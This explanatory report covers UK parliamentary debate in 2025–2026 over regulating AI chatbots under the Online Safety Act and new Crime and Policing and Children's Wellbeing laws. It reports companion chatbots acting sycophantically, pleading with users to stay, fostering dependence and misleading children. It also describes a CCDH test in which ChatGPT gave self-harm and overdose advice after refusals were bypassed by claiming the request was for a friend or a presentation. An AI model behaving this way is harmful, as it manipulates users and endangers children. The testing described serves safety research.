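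MPs and peers have mostly discussed evidence from individual cases. Emily Darlington, a Labour MP, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in March 2026 that companion chatbots are sycophantic products that keep people online to collect their data and cut them off from others, using phrases familiar from grooming and coercive control. Baroness Kidron had introduced her to the parents of a young man who took his own life after becoming addicted to a companion chatbot. Kidron added that parents worried about their children were contacting her.

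Viscount Colville of Culross told the Lords that the network had set up a ChatGPT-5 account in the persona of a 13-year-old, and that within two minutes the chatbot was discussing mental health with the user, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*. One conversation cannot establish how often this happens, but it shows how quickly an ordinary assistant can begin the kind of conversation people associate with companion chatbots. The search duties would depend on whether ChatGPT had consulted the web.

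Ofcom can respond to some extent through the Act's residual category of content harmful to children. Bunting told MPs in 2025 that Ofcom had extended its work to depressive content after finding evidence of how such content affects children. If it found similar evidence about emotionally manipulative messages, it might treat them as another kind of harmful content. It would still have to define them by what they contain, which is difficult if each one looks affectionate. The category also does not protect adults.

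Section 1 of the Act sets out the broader principle that services should be "safe by design". Bunting called this the heart of the Act and said it meant considering safety throughout a company's governance and product design. But when Onwurah asked what safety meant, he referred to illegal content and content harmful to children, so Ofcom's reading of the principle relies on the same categories.

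Woods told the committee in 2026 that the Act has no clear definition of safety by design and suggested borrowing one from product safety law. Under that law, a manufacturer must first try to design a hazard out, then reduce and manage what remains, and rely on remedies only as a last resort. Woods was speaking about online services generally, but for a companion chatbot her approach would mean first asking whether it should plead with users to stay, then considering time reminders or a helpline number. Kidron said that those working on the Act had thought it covered addiction, and that most online problems would ease if companies demanded users' attention less intensely. The committee adopted part of this argument in its April letter, which asked ministers to make sure companies design addictive features out of AI services as well as social media.

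## The network's calls for new law and Parliament's response

The network's 2025 guide called for targeted amendments and new legislation but did not list chatbots among the gaps in the Act. By March 2026, Walsh had included them. A month later Woods, the network's legal adviser, criticised the government's plan for chatbots because she thought it would cover too few harms and let ministers write the rules with little scrutiny.

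Samaritans, the suicide-prevention charity, concentrated on which chatbots the Act covers. In a policy brief to the government in February 2026, it expressed serious concern that some chatbots were unregulated. It pointed out that people increasingly use chatbots for mental health support, often because of long waits for NHS care. When ministers promised to bring chatbots into the Act, Samaritans called this a positive first step.

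The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee recommended legislation on generative AI in 2025, but the government refused, though a minister told MPs that the Technology Secretary had commissioned work to find any gaps in the law, according to Westminster Brief. After the Grok scandal, Yan reported, the government promised to "move fast to shut a legal loophole" and make all chatbot providers follow the illegal-content duties.

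### The amendments of late 2025

By then Baroness Kidron, who advises the network, had tried to change the law through her own amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill, a wide-ranging government bill. Amendment 479 was meant to settle whether generative AI counts as a search service. Amendment 480 dealt more directly with chatbots, which a supporter in the Lords called "astonishingly persuasive", according to Parallel Parliament.

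Viscount Colville of Culross, who signed both amendments, thought Ofcom had added to the confusion. Ofcom's chief executive, Dame Melanie Dawes, had told a Lords committee that the Act covered chatbots, but an Ofcom paper said the definition of a search service applied to only some generative AI search tools. According to Parallel Parliament, when Colville raised the case of Replika, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson of Flint said he would consider the comments.

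Hanson objected that the amendments could duplicate or undermine parts of the Act and create legal uncertainty. This objection has some force for a chatbot that already counts as a search service, but much less for Replika, because the Act probably places no duties on Replika that an amendment could duplicate.

Colville probably named the wrong organisation when he credited the network with testing ChatGPT in the persona of a 13-year-old. According to Westminster Brief, another peer attributed the same findings to the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, including that ChatGPT gave advice on cutting within two minutes and listed pills for an overdose within 40. CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025) also gives two minutes for the advice on cutting. Colville may have meant a separate test, since he referred to ChatGPT-5 and a single account.

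CCDH created accounts for three imaginary American 13-year-olds: one depressed, one fixated on losing weight and one interested in alcohol and drugs. Researchers put 20 prompts to ChatGPT from each account, then repeated every prompt 20 times through the developer interface, which gave them 1,200 responses. They judged 53% of these harmful, and 47% of the harmful responses offered a follow-up suggestion. When ChatGPT refused to answer, the researchers could get round the refusal by saying the request was for a friend or a presentation.

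CCDH's test showed that ChatGPT's safeguards were easy to defeat at the time. All the prompts dealt with dangerous subjects, so the 53% figure does not measure how often an ordinary teenager would receive harmful advice.

### Criminal offences or a power for ministers

Kidron returned in March 2026 with a much tougher proposal. Parallel Parliament's *Report (6th Day)* (2026) records the debate of 18 March, in which she asked the Lords to create criminal offences for supplying dangerous chatbots. Her amendments would have:

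- made it an offence to create or supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism or real-world violence or helps to plan it, threatens national security or encourages activity that threatens public safety, with a maximum sentence of five years
- made it an offence to supply a chatbot that produces illegal content or content harmful to children
- required suppliers to assess the risks of their chatbots, including coercion, sycophancy and designs that create dependence
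- made senior people in a company answerable for its offences
- protected those who test chatbots or enforce the law against them
- let a person ask a court to suspend a chatbot where there was a serious and imminent risk of serious harm

The last of these was for parents. Kidron argued that a family whose child was in danger had nowhere to go for help, because Ofcom does not take up individual complaints and the police do not treat a chatbot as a person they can pursue. Megan Garcia had spoken to members of both Houses earlier that month. Her son Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old American, took his own life after a relationship with a Character.AI chatbot.

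Other peers gave examples of harm that is not obviously illegal. Baroness Benjamin said that children had told Childline, a helpline for young people, about chatbots giving them false mental health diagnoses and advice on restricting their diets. Some chatbots had told children that the abuse they had experienced was not abuse.

Thirty-one organisations and individuals urged lawmakers on 10 March to back Kidron and reject the government's approach, which they said ignored harms beyond illegal content, according to MLex's *Criminalize unsafe AI chatbots, campaigners urge UK government* (2026). MLex's summary does not name the signatories, so it does not show whether the network was one of them. On 18 March, Kidron told the Lords that 45 expert organisations supported her amendments, but she did not name them either.

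The government's alternative, amendment 429B, gave the Secretary of State power to amend any provision of the Act by regulations, to reduce the risks of harm from illegal AI-generated content. The amendment itself contained no rules for chatbots. Powers that let ministers change an Act of Parliament by regulations are known as Henry VIII powers. Both Houses would have to approve the regulations but could not amend them.

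The amendment targeted two of the obstacles that keep chatbots outside the illegal-content duties. Lord Young of Acton, who opposed it, pointed out that it disapplied section 59(14)(a) for illegal AI-generated content. That provision is part of the rule that limits user-to-user duties to user-generated content. Hanson also accepted that the usual requirement to find a guilty state of mind works badly when software produces the content, and said the government had designed the power so that regulations could deal with this.

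Kidron complained that 429B created powers but guaranteed no protection. It did not define a chatbot, and officials had told her they would narrow its scope later. The officials could not promise that the final rules would cover generative AI or search. Colville noted that 429B defined AI only as short for artificial intelligence.

Hanson had better arguments against Kidron's offences than he had offered in 2025. He said they would apply only to companies based in the UK, which would be a serious weakness because companies such as OpenAI and Character.AI are American. He also said they would criminalise people who neither intended nor knew about the harm, and that the wording was loose enough to cover a chatbot that promoted a boxing match. Lord Davies of Gower, for the Conservatives, asked who would go to prison: the engineer, the employee who released the chatbot, the chief executive or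 the investors. He also asked whether Apple would be liable for listing the chatbot in its app store.

Kidron offered to work with both sides of the House to improve the drafting, but there was also a more basic problem with enforcement. She explained that Ofcom could use its enforcement powers against a supplier that committed the offences if the Act already regulated its service. For a chatbot outside the Act, enforcement would have depended on the police and the courts.

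The Lords passed the first of Kidron's amendments, on the offences, by 203 votes to 148. Later the same day they passed 429B, on the power to rewrite the Act, by 83 to 64 (UK Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026). Fewer than half as many peers took part in the second vote.

### What became law in April 2026

MPs rejected the chatbot offences on 14 April, as Figueiredo reported. The government instead offered to report to Parliament on its progress by the end of the year. Kidron dismissed the offer as "process not action" and asked the Lords on 16 April to insist on her amendments. Hanson replied that everyone wanted to protect children and disagreed only about the most effective and enforceable way to do it, according to Parallel Parliament. The bill went back and forth between the Houses until 27 April and became law on 29 April, as Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*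 (2026) shows.

The Act created some AI offences, but they are narrower than those Kidron proposed. According to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026), the offences target AI tools that generate intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and apply to individuals and companies.

The government got its power over AI services in a new section 216A of the Online Safety Act. A second law, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, received Royal Assent on the same day. Part 3 of that law adds section 214A, which lets ministers restrict children's access to internet services.

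| | Section 216A (Crime and Policing Act) | Section 214A (Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rules | The Secretary of State, by regulations | The Secretary of State, by regulations |
| What the rules may do | Amend the Online Safety Act, for example to extend its duties to AI services | Make providers block or limit children's access to particular services or functions |
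| Which harms | Illegal AI-generated content, and use of AI services for priority offences | Any risk of harm to children, including from content |
| Parliament's part | Approve or reject | Approve or reject |

Section 216A lets ministers impose the illegal-content duties that user-to-user and search services already have, and other duties, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. Replika's provider, for example, might then have to assess the risk that its companion encourages a user to commit a crime. But the section did not itself impose that duty. On the day the section became law, MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) described chatbots only as "set to be" brought under the illegal-content rules.

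Section 214A covers more kinds of harm but protects only children. Because the harm need not be illegal, or even come from content, ministers could presumably use it against a companion chatbot that makes teenagers dependent on it. They could keep children off the service or away from a particular function.

The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act also gave ministers three months to report to Parliament on their progress towards the first regulations and when they would make them. Public debate about this power has centred on banning children from social media. In June, Osborne Clarke expected the government to act on that within months.

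### Woods's objections and the case for speed

Before the bills became law, Yan reported that Woods was concerned about how broad the powers were. Woods estimated that ministers could add the equivalent of a third of the Online Safety Act, including rules nobody had foreseen. She did not object to changing one Act through another, which she called "kind of normal".

Woods also expected only "a partial solution" because ministers would be writing chatbot rules to fit a crime bill rather than the problem. The children's bill was broader, as section 214A shows, but it too could deal with only part of the problem. Woods said the government could have announced a strategy in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for legislation, although the speech may already have been full. She thought the government was under pressure to move quickly, partly because the Lords were pushing for a social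 media ban.

PC Gamer's *'No platform gets a free pass'* quotes the government's aim of being able to "act at speed to introduce targeted actions". Hanson argued that no stable technological line separated one kind of chatbot from another, so a definition fixed in an Act might soon be out of date. He promised to consult before making regulations and stressed that either House could reject them.

Ofcom's treatment of search shows that a chatbot can move in or out of the Act when its provider changes one function, which is a reasonable argument for leaving some details to regulations. But it does not explain why ministers needed a power to amend any provision of the Act. Parliament could have written the main duties itself and let ministers update the list of services.

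Lord Clement-Jones, for the Liberal Democrats, sought a compromise. He wanted significant regulations to go through something like the super-affirmative procedure, in which Parliament comments on a draft before voting on the final version. He also wanted assurances that ministers would deal with the problem of intent, require companies to share technical information with Ofcom, and leave alone services that do not use AI. Hanson gave partial assurances on those three points. He offered consultation and a vote on the regulations, but not the extra stage in which Parliament comments on a draft.

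Lord Russell of Liverpool doubted that a vote would be much of a safeguard. He had served on the committee that scrutinises regulations, and said ministers often presented them without a useful explanation or any assessment of their impact. Davies pointed out that a future government could use the same power to remove regulation of AI. Hanson answered that ministers could use it only to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content, which should rule out simply abolishing the duties. A government that wanted weaker rules might still present them as a better way of managing the risk.

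Academics Yan interviewed were divided. Elena Martellozzo, a criminologist at Middlesex University, said the powers were not necessarily unlimited because they were tied to specific harms. Elena Abrusci, a law lecturer at Brunel University, noted that ministers could already add offences to the Act by regulations, but described Parliament's remaining supervision as "extremely limited". Owen Bennett, a former head of international online safety at Ofcom, worried about public trust, because the Act's defenders can say that Parliament debated it for years but could not say the same of rules a minister added later. Critics also told Yan that companies might use the lack of debate to challenge the rules, and that a long legal dispute could then cancel out the time saved by the quicker route.

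### Whether to amend the Act or replace it

Some lawyers doubted that the Act was a good place for chatbot rules. In Pinsent Masons' *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’*, the firm's Lauro Fava said that chatbots would probably need their own rules, which would further complicate legislation that was already too prescriptive. An analysis from CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, attributes the difficulty to the Act's basic categories of user-to-user and search service, which do not easily fit what a chatbot does. Parliament passed the Act nearly a year after ChatGPT appeared but wrote it mainly for earlier concerns.

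If that is right, regulations that only add "AI services" to the existing duties will carry over many requirements that do not fit private chats, such as takedown systems. Ministers would have to rewrite the duties to focus on how a company trains, tests and designs its chatbot. Section 216A appears wide enough to allow this, which is an argument in its favour, but ministers would then make the most important choices in regulations that Parliament cannot amend.

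Woods still preferred to build on the Act. On 3 November 2026 she told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee that enforcement was only just beginning, and that an entirely new system would take time to introduce and would discourage companies from complying with the present one. She was discussing the regime as a whole. The committee had begun with an Ofcom finding that children's exposure to harmful content had not changed significantly nine months after the children's duties came into force. Woods thought the law could best keep up with new products by making companies examine what they are developing. A duty of that kind would suit chatbots better than rules about removing posts.

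Damian Collins, the former MP who chaired Parliament's scrutiny of the draft Online Safety Bill, told the committee that Ofcom denied that the Act requires platforms to look for illegal content proactively. In his view, Parliament had plainly intended it to. Ministers will have to settle this dispute if they extend the same duties to chatbots. A stranger may see an illegal post on a social network and report it, but only the user can complain about a private conversation with a companion chatbot, and that user may be a child who trusts it.
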